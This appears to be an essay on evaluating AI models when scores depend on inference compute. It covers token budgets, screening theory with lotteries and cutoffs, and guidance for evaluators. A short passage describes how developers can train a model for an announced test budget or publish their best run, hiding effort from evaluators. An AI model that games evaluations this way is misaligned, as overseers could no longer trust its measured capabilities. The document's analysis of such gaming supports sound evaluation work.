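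The budget has an even bigger effect on time horizons. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. When AISI raised the budget for its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend across models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. According to AISI, longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first, and newer models are the ones that could have finished them. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about the speed of AI progress just because they chose different token budgets.

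Some of this increase comes from longer tasks rather than extra effort in the school model's sense. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use ten times as many tokens simply because the job is ten times as long, just as a person would need ten times the hours. The post suggests measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If that fraction stays constant while the model takes on longer tasks, the model has become more capable, and its results don't come from paying more for the same work. The post's charts use invented data, so they don't show how much recent progress comes from either source. An evaluator could apply this by setting each task's budget in proportion to the time a human would need.

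### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A score can rise for several reasons. One model might solve five tasks out of ten on every attempt, while another solves each of the ten on half its attempts. Both score 50%, but a user who can check answers and retry will solve far more tasks with the second. McFadyen and colleagues therefore split the differences between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, *reliability* is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and *efficiency* is how many output tokens a success takes.

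Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excludes The Last Ones because that benchmark is a single task. Going from the oldest model to the newest raised the chance of reaching a task of average difficulty by an estimated 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter of the tokens that the oldest did on the capture-the-flag tasks and about 19% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could hide an efficiency gain, but the results were similar when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve. (FrontierMath had too few of those to check.) Most of the progress between generations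 therefore came from solving new tasks and solving old ones more consistently.

### Turning a curve into a decision

METR's note reviews ways to summarise a curve. Suppose two models have these scores:

| Spending per task | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% |
| $10 | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 62% | 85% |

Evaluators usually report a benchmark result as the *score at fixed spending*. Model C scores higher than Model D at $1, the two tie at $10, and D scores higher at $100. METR considers this measure sufficient if scores level off early and the evaluator spends enough to reach that point. Evaluators sometimes report the score at a practical plateau, where further spending adds little. C's score plateaus at around 60%, but D's is still rising at $100, so D has no plateau score to report.

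*Spending at fixed score* suits a buyer who needs a particular score. C needs $1 to score 50%, and D needs between $1 and $10. To score 80%, D needs less than $100, while C doesn't reach 80% at any level of spending in the table. The measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the required score.

METR defines a model's *score net of cost* as the score that a free model would need to be as valuable as that model at its best level of spending. This depends on how much a solved task is worth. If it is worth $20, Model C at $1 per task brings in $10 on average and leaves $9 after costs. At $10 per task it would leave only $2. A free model would have to solve 45% of the tasks to be worth $9, so C's net score is 45%. D's is 25%. If a solved task is worth $1,000, C does best at $10 per task, with a net score of 59%, and D does best at $100, with a net score of 75%. C is the better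 choice when a solved task is worth less than $90, the two are equally good from $90 to $360, and D is better above $360.

This last measure answers the objection that a curve leaves the decision open, though the result differs from buyer to buyer. The simple calculation in the example might mislead some buyers, because it values every percentage point equally. METR notes that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%, because no one needs to check the work of a fully reliable system.

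### Whether there is one skill to separate out

Screening theory treats skill as a single number. Its formula, q = s × e, implies that a model with twice the skill reaches any given score with half the compute. This can hold even if real curves bend. Suppose the score is q = f(s × e), where f is an increasing function that can flatten to any degree. A principal who knows f can convert every score back into s × e and apply the lottery to the converted scores. But all models' curves must have the same shape, so that on a logarithmic compute axis each is a copy of the others shifted sideways. METR observes that if new models differed from old ones only by such a shift, the spending needed to reach a fixed score would be a sufficient measure of ability.

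There is some evidence for such sideways shifts. Skill comes largely from training, but developers can partly make up for less training with more inference. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord explores what a move towards inference would mean for governance, including rules that regulate models by training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for how much extra inference makes up for a given reduction in training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens. The best models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score.

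Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold saving in training requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or a factor of 25. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders. Both also measure inference in tokens instead of computation, and a model with less training is often smaller, so each of its tokens takes less computation. If the rate of exchange between training and inference were the same at every score and on every task, training would act like s in the formula.

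The rate does not hold that widely. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off in every period, so beyond some point no amount of inference makes up for missing training. The rate also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests conversations that involve tools. McFadyen and colleagues also find that newer models solve tasks that older ones did not solve at any budget in the study, which is hard to reconcile with a pure sideways shift.

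Part of the screening argument would still hold if models had different ceilings. Lower odds of acceptance deter the less skilled applicant first, as long as the better of two applicants always needs less effort for the same score. Models could then be ranked by skill even if no simple formula connected their curves. The ranking fails when curves cross, because one model then needs less compute to reach a modest score and the other needs less to reach a high one. Which developer is deterred first by lower odds would then depend on the score.

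Models can change rank as inference compute increases. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with token limits from 64 to 4,096. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92% and no other model exceeded 80%. The leader changed with the token limit on all three of their benchmarks, although some of the narrower leads could be due to chance.

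Those limits are tiny by current standards, and an answer that runs into the limit counts as wrong, so some of the crossing reflects how much a model writes before it answers. On a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-OSS came first at 4,096 tokens, but Qwen-3 32B came first on the problems that all four models had finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider performance within the budget and performance with enough tokens equally legitimate to measure. They also found that, after allowing for cut-off answers, models went from right to wrong on 3% to 19% of questions when given more tokens. Unlike in the school model, more effort does not always raise a score.

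Models that score equally at one compute budget can score differently at a larger one. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks that ran for hours. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores, which then diverged. Zheng and colleagues describe each model's progress on a type of task by its early score and its growth, κ. In their equation, doubling the compute multiplies the odds of the score by 2^κ, where the odds are the score divided by its shortfall from 100%.

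Suppose two models both score 30% early on, and κ is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With ten times the compute, the first reaches 35% and the second 46%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the early score alone. Zheng and colleagues found that the early score and the growth were associated with different mixtures of abilities, and that the mixtures varied by type of task. They had only four or five models for each type, so the particular mixtures are uncertain. The main pattern in the models' scores on 29 other benchmarks does favour something like general skill, since a model good at one tended to be good at the rest.

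Effort is also hard to reduce to one number, because the same number of tokens can improve scores by different amounts. On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total among ten separate attempts, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that three sessions did much better than either one long session or ten short ones on a packing puzzle with 100 million tokens. Feedback also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they did not.

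Developers can even choose the shape of a curve through training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes training small models on mathematics with a fixed limit of between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer, and no reward for answers left unfinished at the limit. The models became more accurate within the limit but gained less from additional tokens. A developer who knew an evaluator's test budget could train for it, and the token log would look normal. A full curve could expose this, because the score would flatten soon after the announced budget. But training on tasks that closely resemble the test might raise the score at every budget, and the curve could not reveal that. The evaluator would then face hidden effort again, much as a school does.

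A single skill number seems a fair approximation for models that are far apart in skill. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best models with more training scored higher at any inference budget, and gpt-oss-120b beat the smaller gpt-oss model on every benchmark. A single number is a poor guide to models of similar skill, because their curves are more likely to cross, and a firm deciding what to deploy will usually choose between such models.

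### What a deployer is paying for

As in any competence test, a firm needs to know how the model performs at the budget it will pay for in daily use. Suppose the applicants in the four-applicant example are AI systems, and the firm will run whichever it accepts with effort of 0.5 per task. The required skill of 1.5 then corresponds to a score of 0.75. If the firm tests all four with effort of 0.5, the less skilled systems score 0.55 and the skilled ones 1.0, so a cutoff of 0.75 separates them perfectly. The firm needs only one point on each system's curve, measured in conditions that match its own, and can do without a lottery or an estimate of skill. A company whose code has automatic tests should look at results with feedback, and one that wants answers to open questions should look at results without it.

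For such a firm, the rest of the curve matters mainly when its circumstances change or its users differ. In the example above, a customer with a $20 problem should choose a different model from one with a $1,000 problem. AISI also points out that falling token prices let firms use more compute, so a firm that can afford only the one-dollar point today may later run the same model at what is now the ten-dollar point. A general measure of skill helps predict performance on tasks the firm hasn't tested, and even a rough one may be the best evidence available.

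A firm also does not have to give every task the same compute budget. Zheng and colleagues developed a rule that stops a run when further progress no longer seems worth the compute. In a replay of past runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered the score by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. A firm using such a rule would want to know how the model scores under the firm's stopping rule, which a curve of scores at fixed budgets shows only approximately.

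A firm that chooses its compute budget by looking at every point on a curve and picking the most attractive will tend to pick one where the model scored well by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers it takes to guard against this when a model samples several answers and a checking program keeps the best. To estimate the curve at 64 budgets at once, within about three percentage points and with 95% confidence, a standard design needs 192,000 answers on a 100-question benchmark. That is 1,920 answers per question, whereas McFadyen and colleagues made ten runs per task. Sarkar and Baichoo show that evaluators can avoid much of this sampling by reusing the same questions, because most of the variation comes from differences between questions. A firm that fixes its budget before it sees the results needs to measure only that one point.

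Scores at the highest levels of compute can be impractical to measure. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), the only sure way to know what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. AISI is trying to forecast such results from runs that use less compute. Zheng and colleagues had some success forecasting later scores, with a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for assuming that scores would stay the same. But they forecast only from 60% of the budget to 100%, or from eight hours to twelve. A firm that wants to predict scores at ten times its present budget would have to extrapolate much further.

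## The case for giving every model enough compute and using a cutoff

An evaluator can test every model with the same generous compute budget and accept those that reach a fixed score, rather than forecast how each would do with more compute. The lottery paper offers good theoretical support for this simpler rule, because a lottery helps only when the school can neither see nor change its applicants' budgets.

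### One budget for everybody

Suppose every applicant in the school model has the same effort budget b, and the school knows what it is. Beyhaghi and colleagues prove that a cutoff at the required skill times the budget, τ × b, is then the best possible rule. To reach that score, an applicant with skill s needs effort of

(τ × b)/s.

The required effort fits within the budget b exactly when τ/s is at most 1, or equivalently when s is at least τ. Budgets in the model never exceed 1, the value of admission, so any effort within a person's budget is also worthwhile. The cutoff therefore admits the same people as a school that could see skill directly would.

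In the four-applicant example, the required skill is 1.5. If all four applicants had a budget of 1, they could score 1.1 or 2, and a cutoff of 1.5 would separate them. With a budget of 0.5, they could score 0.55 or 1.0, and the right cutoff would be 0.75. The school's payoff is 0.25 in both cases, compared with 0.239 from the best lottery when budgets are hidden. The school also needs to know much less, because this cutoff depends only on the required skill and the common budget, while a lottery has to match the skill of the weaker applicants.

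### Adding to budgets the school cannot see

A school can rarely give its applicants identical effort budgets, but someone may be able to increase the budgets they have. Beyhaghi and colleagues consider a uniform subsidy, paid for by a third party, that adds the same amount d to every applicant's budget, for instance by running their errands. Applicants can spend the extra time on leisure instead, so effort is as burdensome to them as before. They state that a large enough subsidy always lets the school do as well as it would with full information.

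This is because no applicant will spend more than 1 on a place worth 1. Once the smallest budget plus the subsidy is at least 1, budgets no longer constrain anyone, and all applicants behave as if they had a common budget of 1. The known-budget result then applies, with a cutoff at τ. In the example, a subsidy of 0.5 and a cutoff of 1.5 are enough.

With only two skill levels, a far smaller subsidy works. Less skilled applicants won't try for any score above 1.1, because it would take them more than 1 in effort. A skilled applicant with the small budget needs slightly more than 0.55 to pass that score, so the subsidy only has to be slightly more than 0.05. For example, with a subsidy of 0.06 and a cutoff of 1.11, less skilled applicants would need effort of 1.009 and stay away. Skilled applicants would need 0.555, and even those with the smaller budget now have 0.56, so the school gets the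 full 0.25.

This small subsidy still requires the school to know the lower skill level. If that level is actually 1.2, the less skilled applicant with the large budget can reach 1.11 with effort of 0.925, and the payoff drops to 0.175. The larger subsidy, with its cutoff of 1.5, still yields 0.25.

A subsidy below 0.05 also helps if the school keeps the lottery. Adding 0.025 to every budget raises the skilled, small-budget applicant's chance of admission from 0.909 to 0.955 and the school's payoff from 0.239 to 0.244. Less skilled applicants gain nothing from higher scores under the lottery, so they leave the extra budget unused.

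If the school had to pay for the subsidy itself, the lottery would be a strong alternative. Perfect selection is worth 0.1 more per applicant than the best cutoff without a subsidy, but only 0.011 more than the best lottery.

### If effort costs the applicant nothing

These subsidies work because effort is costly to applicants. If it cost nothing, everyone who could reach the cutoff would do so, and the school could separate the two groups only by what they are able to score. The skilled applicant with the small budget can score 2 × (0.5 + d), and the less skilled applicant with the large budget can score 1.1 × (1 + d). The first exceeds the second when

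1 + 2d > 1.1 + 1.1d, or d > 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111.

| Subsidy | Attainable score: skill 2, budget 0.5 | Attainable score: skill 1.1, budget 1 | Best cutoff's payoff, costly effort | Best cutoff's payoff, free effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.06 | 1.12 | 1.166 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.12 | 1.24 | 1.232 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference grows quickly as skills get closer together. With skills of 1.9 and 2, and a required skill in between, the subsidy must exceed 0.45 if effort is costly and 9 if it is free. An equal subsidy does not narrow the gap between budgets, and the skilled applicant has to overcome that gap with a very small advantage per unit of effort.

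Giving every applicant the same total budget avoids this problem. With a budget of 1, the less skilled score at most 1.9 and the skilled can score 2, whether or not they mind the work. This matters for AI because a model probably doesn't weigh the tokens it uses against the chance of acceptance, and neither does its developer if the evaluator pays. An evaluator should therefore set a common total budget instead of adding to whatever the developer provides.

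### What an evaluator can control

An evaluator who runs the test can set a token limit, log what each model uses and pay the bill. Sometimes the log alone is enough to rule out greater effort, measured in tokens, as the reason one model outscored another. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit-layout tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million.

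In the school model, scores rise in a straight line and the more skilled applicant always leads, so any common budget works as well as any other. The ranking of real models can change as the limit rises, so an evaluator who gives every model equal compute still has to decide how much. The enough-compute position is that the limit should be high enough that raising it further would barely change the scores. Then it also matters much less if one model had twice the compute of another.

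Budgets can still be private, most obviously when the developer runs the test. Outsiders then depend on the developer to disclose the compute, the software around the model and the number of attempts. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark ten times and publishes the best result. If scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score will be about 3 points too high on average. Outsiders could not detect this from the published run's token count, even if that count were correct.

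An independent evaluator can still miss some of the effort a developer put into raising a model's score. The developer may have trained the model for the announced token limit, or tuned it for months on similar tasks. Evaluators also usually reach a model through a company that hosts it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some let it process less text at once. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance for outside evaluators.

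### How much compute is enough

The obvious method is to raise the token limit until the curve flattens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

They had too few runs to draw that distinction reliably. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one success adds 0.2 points. A curve counts as flat if it has one success in the last doubling, but as rising if it has two. FrontierMath has twelve tasks, or 60 runs per curve, so a single late success gives a growth rate of 5.5 points. An evaluator basing a decision on flatness would need many more runs or a less strict standard.

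Scores can also start rising after a flat stretch. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, a chart of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens. AISI's data suggest a way to anticipate such cases. The smallest number of tokens any agent used to solve a task grows with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as that time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. By AISI's estimate, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The relationship is loose and comes only from software and cyber tasks, but it can show before testing that a budget is far too small.

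The way a model uses its tokens matters too. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several methods on 15 hard coding tasks with the model Sonnet 4. Picking the best of several independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, so an evaluator who tried only this method would have concluded that 1,000 tokens were enough. A loop in which the model revised its work after feedback solved 58% with 1,000 tokens, 93% with 5,000, and nearly all with 20,000. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the difference is large, and it means that a plateau in scores is evidence about the model and the testing method together.

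AISI is working to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped growing with more compute. This is a weaker requirement than waiting for the score to stop rising, because a model that solves no new tasks may still become more reliable on the ones it can solve, say from two successes in five runs to four. A budget large enough to show which tasks a model can solve may therefore be too small for a firm whose cutoff is an average success rate.

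Researchers at METR suggest another stopping point in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the newsletter joelbkr. They consider a budget adequate if performance has levelled off or, for anyone who cares about cost, if running the AI has cost more than paying a human to do the same task. The cost criterion works even if performance never levels off, but many published tests stop well short of it. On WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems, agents use at most a few dollars of compute on tasks that would take hundreds of dollars of human labour.

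Agents don't always use the budget they have. According to the same post, several models stopped after two to four hours on average on PostTrainBench, which allows ten, even though longer runs tended to score higher. An evaluator can prompt an agent to continue, as McFadyen and colleagues did. On four of the five main benchmarks, at least 92% of their runs without feedback ended because the software stopped them when the model kept giving equivalent answers. On TerminalBench, 34.5% used up all their tokens, so raising the limit alone would probably have helped most there.

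### Paying for it

Budgets this large are expensive. In the SWE-Bench Pro experiment, each model attempted 100 tasks ten times with a cap of 30 million tokens per run, so one model could have used up to 30 billion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would be $30,000 for one model on one benchmark, although most runs ended early.

Forecasting scores from runs that use less compute would reduce the cost of testing most. AISI is developing methods for this, but the forecasts by Zheng and colleagues covered less than a doubling of compute, which is too little to show that a model's score levels off at ten times the budget.

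Cutting the number of repeated runs is easier. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that tracks the uncertainty in a model's estimated score as results come in. It stops sampling once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and it requires more data when successes are very rare. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the score estimates. The reduction would be smaller if the evaluator had planned fewer runs. The program also doesn't shorten individual runs, so a run that needs 100 million tokens will still use that many.

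### What current guidance asks for

In its 2026 guidance, the international network recommends that evaluators choose a reasoning-effort setting that suits the purpose of the test and report it with the results. It also recommends that they record which settings they tried and discarded, and keep full logs. The network considers it best practice to fix the research plan before collecting data, which would also limit selective reporting.

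Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade every model the same way. They may use different prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This complicates the idea of a common budget, because two models with the same token limit have not had an equal chance if the evaluator spent a week adapting the software to one of them.

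Such adaptation also uses up test questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a 100-question benchmark, that might leave 25 questions. If a model solves 60% of them, its score has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could easily decide whether it passes a 65% cutoff. The network adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages.

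None of this sets a required minimum of compute. The guidance focuses on simpler automated tests, for which it describes token budgets as less relevant than for tests of agents, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on how the industry tests for dangerous capabilities, likewise recommends consistent techniques across models and several runs with varied prompts. It also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, which would help when the developer runs the test. AISI says that leading providers now support sound evaluation and reporting practices, but it doesn't name the providers or describe what they report.

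### When the curve keeps rising

The case for giving every model enough compute is hard to defend if scores never level off as compute increases. AISI found that scores on TerminalBench kept improving even at ten times the token budget that public evaluations typically report. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. METR's researchers were surprised that scores on their research-engineering benchmark didn't level off as they added more attempts.

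*When Agents Slow Down* found that all four agent systems kept improving on all four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although their gains shrank at large budgets. The paper measures quality with Elo, a chess rating system based on how often one result beats another. Taking the best of ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 Elo points, which corresponds to odds of ten to one. This is because the larger group is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt overall, however slight the improvement. An Elo curve can therefore keep climbing while the results barely get better, whereas a success rate has to level off at or below 100%.

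With a cutoff, though, the evaluator only needs to know whether a model will end up above or below the mark. Suppose the mark is 70%. A model at 75% has passed even if its curve is still rising. A model at 40% that gains five points with each tenfold increase in compute would need a million times more to reach 70%, so an evaluator can reasonably reject it. A model at 65% with the same growth might pass with ten times the compute, so it is worth testing with a larger budget. This works as long as growth doesn't suddenly speed up, as it did on The Last Ones.

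A more serious objection is that test results at a generous budget may not show which model is best for a customer who will spend less. In the earlier example of Models C and D, D scores 85% at $100 per task and C scores 62%, yet C is the better choice for a customer whose problems are worth $20 each. With a cutoff of 70% at $100, D would pass and C would fail. Firms that know what they will spend should test at that level, as advocates of the curve position recommend. Testing with enough compute suits an evaluator who serves many users, or who can't predict what those users will spend.

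Some of those users may eventually run the model with more compute than the evaluator did. This does little harm in a competence test, because extra compute usually helps a model that has already passed, and a rejected developer can ask for a retest with more compute. Testing with too little compute is a much worse mistake in a danger test, because the model may be able to do something the evaluator had ruled out.

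### When prices fall

Users can afford more each year even if their budgets don't grow. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls thirteenfold a year on average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost falls fastest just after models first reach a score, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond's science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

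The rate also varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another.

An evaluator can allow for this by testing at a higher budget than users can afford today. If the test budget is ten times higher and costs fall thirteenfold a year, users can afford it after about eleven months. That takes little more than six months at the initial rate of 75-fold a year, and about a year and a half at the slower rate of 4.7-fold. An approval based on a fixed budget should therefore have an expiry date, which should be soon for a frontier model.

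The price of running a model that has already passed its test probably falls more slowly than these periods suggest. Epoch AI's figures track the cheapest way to reach a score with any model, so much of the fall comes from new models replacing old ones, and each new model needs its own test.

The effect of a price cut also depends on how steeply a model's score rises with compute. A year of falling prices buys thirteen times the compute, or about 1.1 tenfold increases, if the whole fall applies to the model. A model that gains ten points per tenfold increase would then gain about 11 points. A model just inside McFadyen and colleagues' limit for a flat curve would gain about one point.

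## Whether the theory ever favours a lower score over a higher one

The lottery and the cutoffs described so far all treat a higher exhibited score at least as well as a lower one. In the school model, a rule that sometimes favours the lower score can't do better, because applicants can deliberately score lower. Such a rule can do better when applicants can't do this and the principal doesn't know their budgets.

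### Why applicants can undo a falling rule

Suppose a school accepts a score of 60 and rejects a score of 80. A student who can score 80 can also score 60 with less work, so nobody hands in an 80. If the school began accepting 80s as well, nothing would change, since 60 would still be enough.

Beyhaghi and colleagues show in a monotonicity lemma that at least one optimal rule never gives a higher score a lower chance of acceptance. The proof takes any rule that does and changes each score's chance to the highest that the rule gave at that score or any lower one.

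| Score | Old chance of admission | Flattened chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The new rule changes only the odds at 70. Under the old rule, nobody aimed for 70, because 60 took less effort and gave better odds. Under the new rule, 70 gives the same odds as 60 but still takes more effort, so nobody aims for it. All applicants make the same choices as before, and the school's payoff is the same.

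A rule that sometimes gives a higher score a lower chance of admission can still tie for best. In the four-applicant example, the school could admit with probability q/1.1 up to a score of 1.1 and reject everything higher. Its payoff would still be 0.239, because no applicant scores above 1.1 under that lottery.

The proof doesn't depend on what the school wants, so it also covers a principal who wants to reject dangerous systems as well as weak ones. It works even if applicants don't mind effort, provided they are willing to score lower when that improves their odds. But they must be able to control their scores precisely. If a student who aims for 60 sometimes gets 80 by luck, flattening the rule changes who gets in, and the proof fails.

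### Admission ordered by attainable score

The chance of admission does fall at some point in the four-applicant example if one lists the applicants by the scores they could have produced. The table shows this for the best lottery, q/1.1.

| Attainable score | Skill | Exhibited score | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.909 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

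From top to bottom, the odds in the first column rise, drop back to zero and rise again. Beyhaghi and colleagues call this kind of outcome counterintuitive. However, the odds never fall as the exhibited score rises. The school would admit anyone who handed in a 1.1, but the less skilled applicant with the large budget has no reason to hand one in.

### When nobody can hold back

Now suppose the school records each applicant's score at full budget, and applicants cannot respond to the rule. The four scores are then 0.55, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The two skilled applicants score 1.0 and 2.0, so the best rule accepts those scores and rejects 1.1. This rule selects perfectly and yields a payoff of 0.25, while the best cutoff still yields 0.15.

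This success disappears once applicants can choose their scores. The less skilled applicant who could reach 1.1 stops at 1.0 instead and gets in, so the payoff falls back to 0.15. This follows from the lemma, because flattening this rule produces a plain cutoff at 1.0.

| Rule | Payoff if scores are recorded at full budget | Payoff if applicants choose their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
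| Accept only 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Lottery, q/1.1 | 0.089 | 0.239 |

The lottery and the falling rule therefore suit opposite situations. A lottery works by discouraging effort, so it is worse than a cutoff when nobody chooses how much effort to make. The falling rule relies on applicants using their full budgets even when that gets them rejected.

The falling rule is also sensitive to measurement error, because its advantage over a cutoff comes from distinguishing a score of 1.0 from one of 1.1. If each recorded score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best falling rule yields about 0.18 and the best cutoff about 0.15. The error therefore removes roughly two thirds of the advantage.

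Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, study passively recorded scores in general. In one of their examples, a journal receives papers whose true grades are C+ (10%), B− (40%), B+ (40%) and A− (10%). Referees grade a paper correctly 80% of the time and otherwise grade it two steps too high or too low, with equal probability. Every paper they grade A is a B+ paper graded too high, since no true A papers exist and an A− paper can only be graded B, A− or A+. If the editor accepts everything graded A or above, the average accepted paper is close to a B+. Lowering the bar to A− lets in more papers and raises the average, because the added papers are all true A− papers. An editor who accepted grades of A− and A+ but rejected A would publish only true A− papers.

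The second example looks more like a test with hidden budgets. Quality is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and each score equals quality plus or minus 0.5 with equal probability. A score of 0.1 can therefore only come from a quality of −0.4, while the lower score of −0.1 can only come from a quality of 0.4. The best rule accepts scores from −0.5 to 0 and from 0.5 to 1, which selects exactly the candidates with positive quality. It earns an average of 1/8 per candidate, twice as much as the best cutoff.

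A falling rule, which favours a lower score over a higher one, can make sense even when people respond to incentives. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a venture whose profit equals the manager's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus either 0 or 1 depending on luck. A profit of 1.0 means the manager was lucky and made no effort, while a profit of 0.1 means the manager was unlucky and made an effort of 0.1. The owner can therefore sensibly pay less for the higher profit. This works because the manager in the model can't destroy profit. A lucky manager who could throw away 0.9 would report 0.1 and collect the higher pay, much as the less skilled applicant stops at 1.0.

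### When a higher score is always better news

For passively recorded scores, the question is whether a higher score is always stronger evidence of high skill. Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if, whatever the principal believed beforehand, the chance that skill exceeds any given level is at least as high after the first observation as after the second, and higher for some levels.

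Milgrom shows that higher scores are always more favourable exactly when they have the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Take any two skill levels, s_H above s_L, and let f(q | s) be how likely a score q is for someone with skill s. The property requires the ratio

f(q | s_H) / f(q | s_L)

to rise with q. (A weaker version lets it stay level, in which case a higher score is never worse news.) With the scores recorded at full budget in the four-applicant example, the ratio is zero at 0.55, infinite at 1.0, zero again at 1.1 and infinite at 2.0, so the property fails.

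Whether it holds depends on how budgets are distributed. An applicant who spends the whole budget scores q = s × b, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log q = log s + log b.

The log of the budget now acts like random noise added to the log of skill. If budgets are independent of skill, the weaker version of the property holds exactly when the density of log b is log-concave, by a result in Zou (2025), *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*. A density is a curve showing how common each value is, and it is *log-concave* if its logarithm never bends upwards. This means that each doubling of the budget must multiply its frequency by no more than the previous doubling did. For example, if budgets around 2 are half as common as budgets around 1, budgets around 4 can be at most half as common as budgets around 2.

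This condition works because any score could come from a skilled applicant with a modest budget or a less skilled one with a larger budget. In both cases, a 10% higher score requires a 10% larger budget. With a log-concave density, that increase never makes the larger budget more plausible relative to the modest one, so a higher score either strengthens the evidence for skill or leaves it unchanged.

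This pattern breaks when budgets are clustered, because a slightly higher score can then indicate a less skilled applicant. In the example, a skilled applicant needs a budget of 0.5 to score 1.0, and half of the skilled applicants have it. A less skilled applicant would need 0.909, which none of them have. To score 1.1, a skilled applicant would need 0.55, which falls in the gap between the clusters, while a less skilled applicant would need 1, which half of them have.

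If budgets are instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, filling the gap, the theory again favours higher scores over lower ones. Every applicant scoring below 1.0 is less skilled, about 35% of those between 1.0 and 1.1 are skilled, and everyone above 1.1 is skilled. The best rule is now a cutoff just above 1.1, with a payoff of 0.225.

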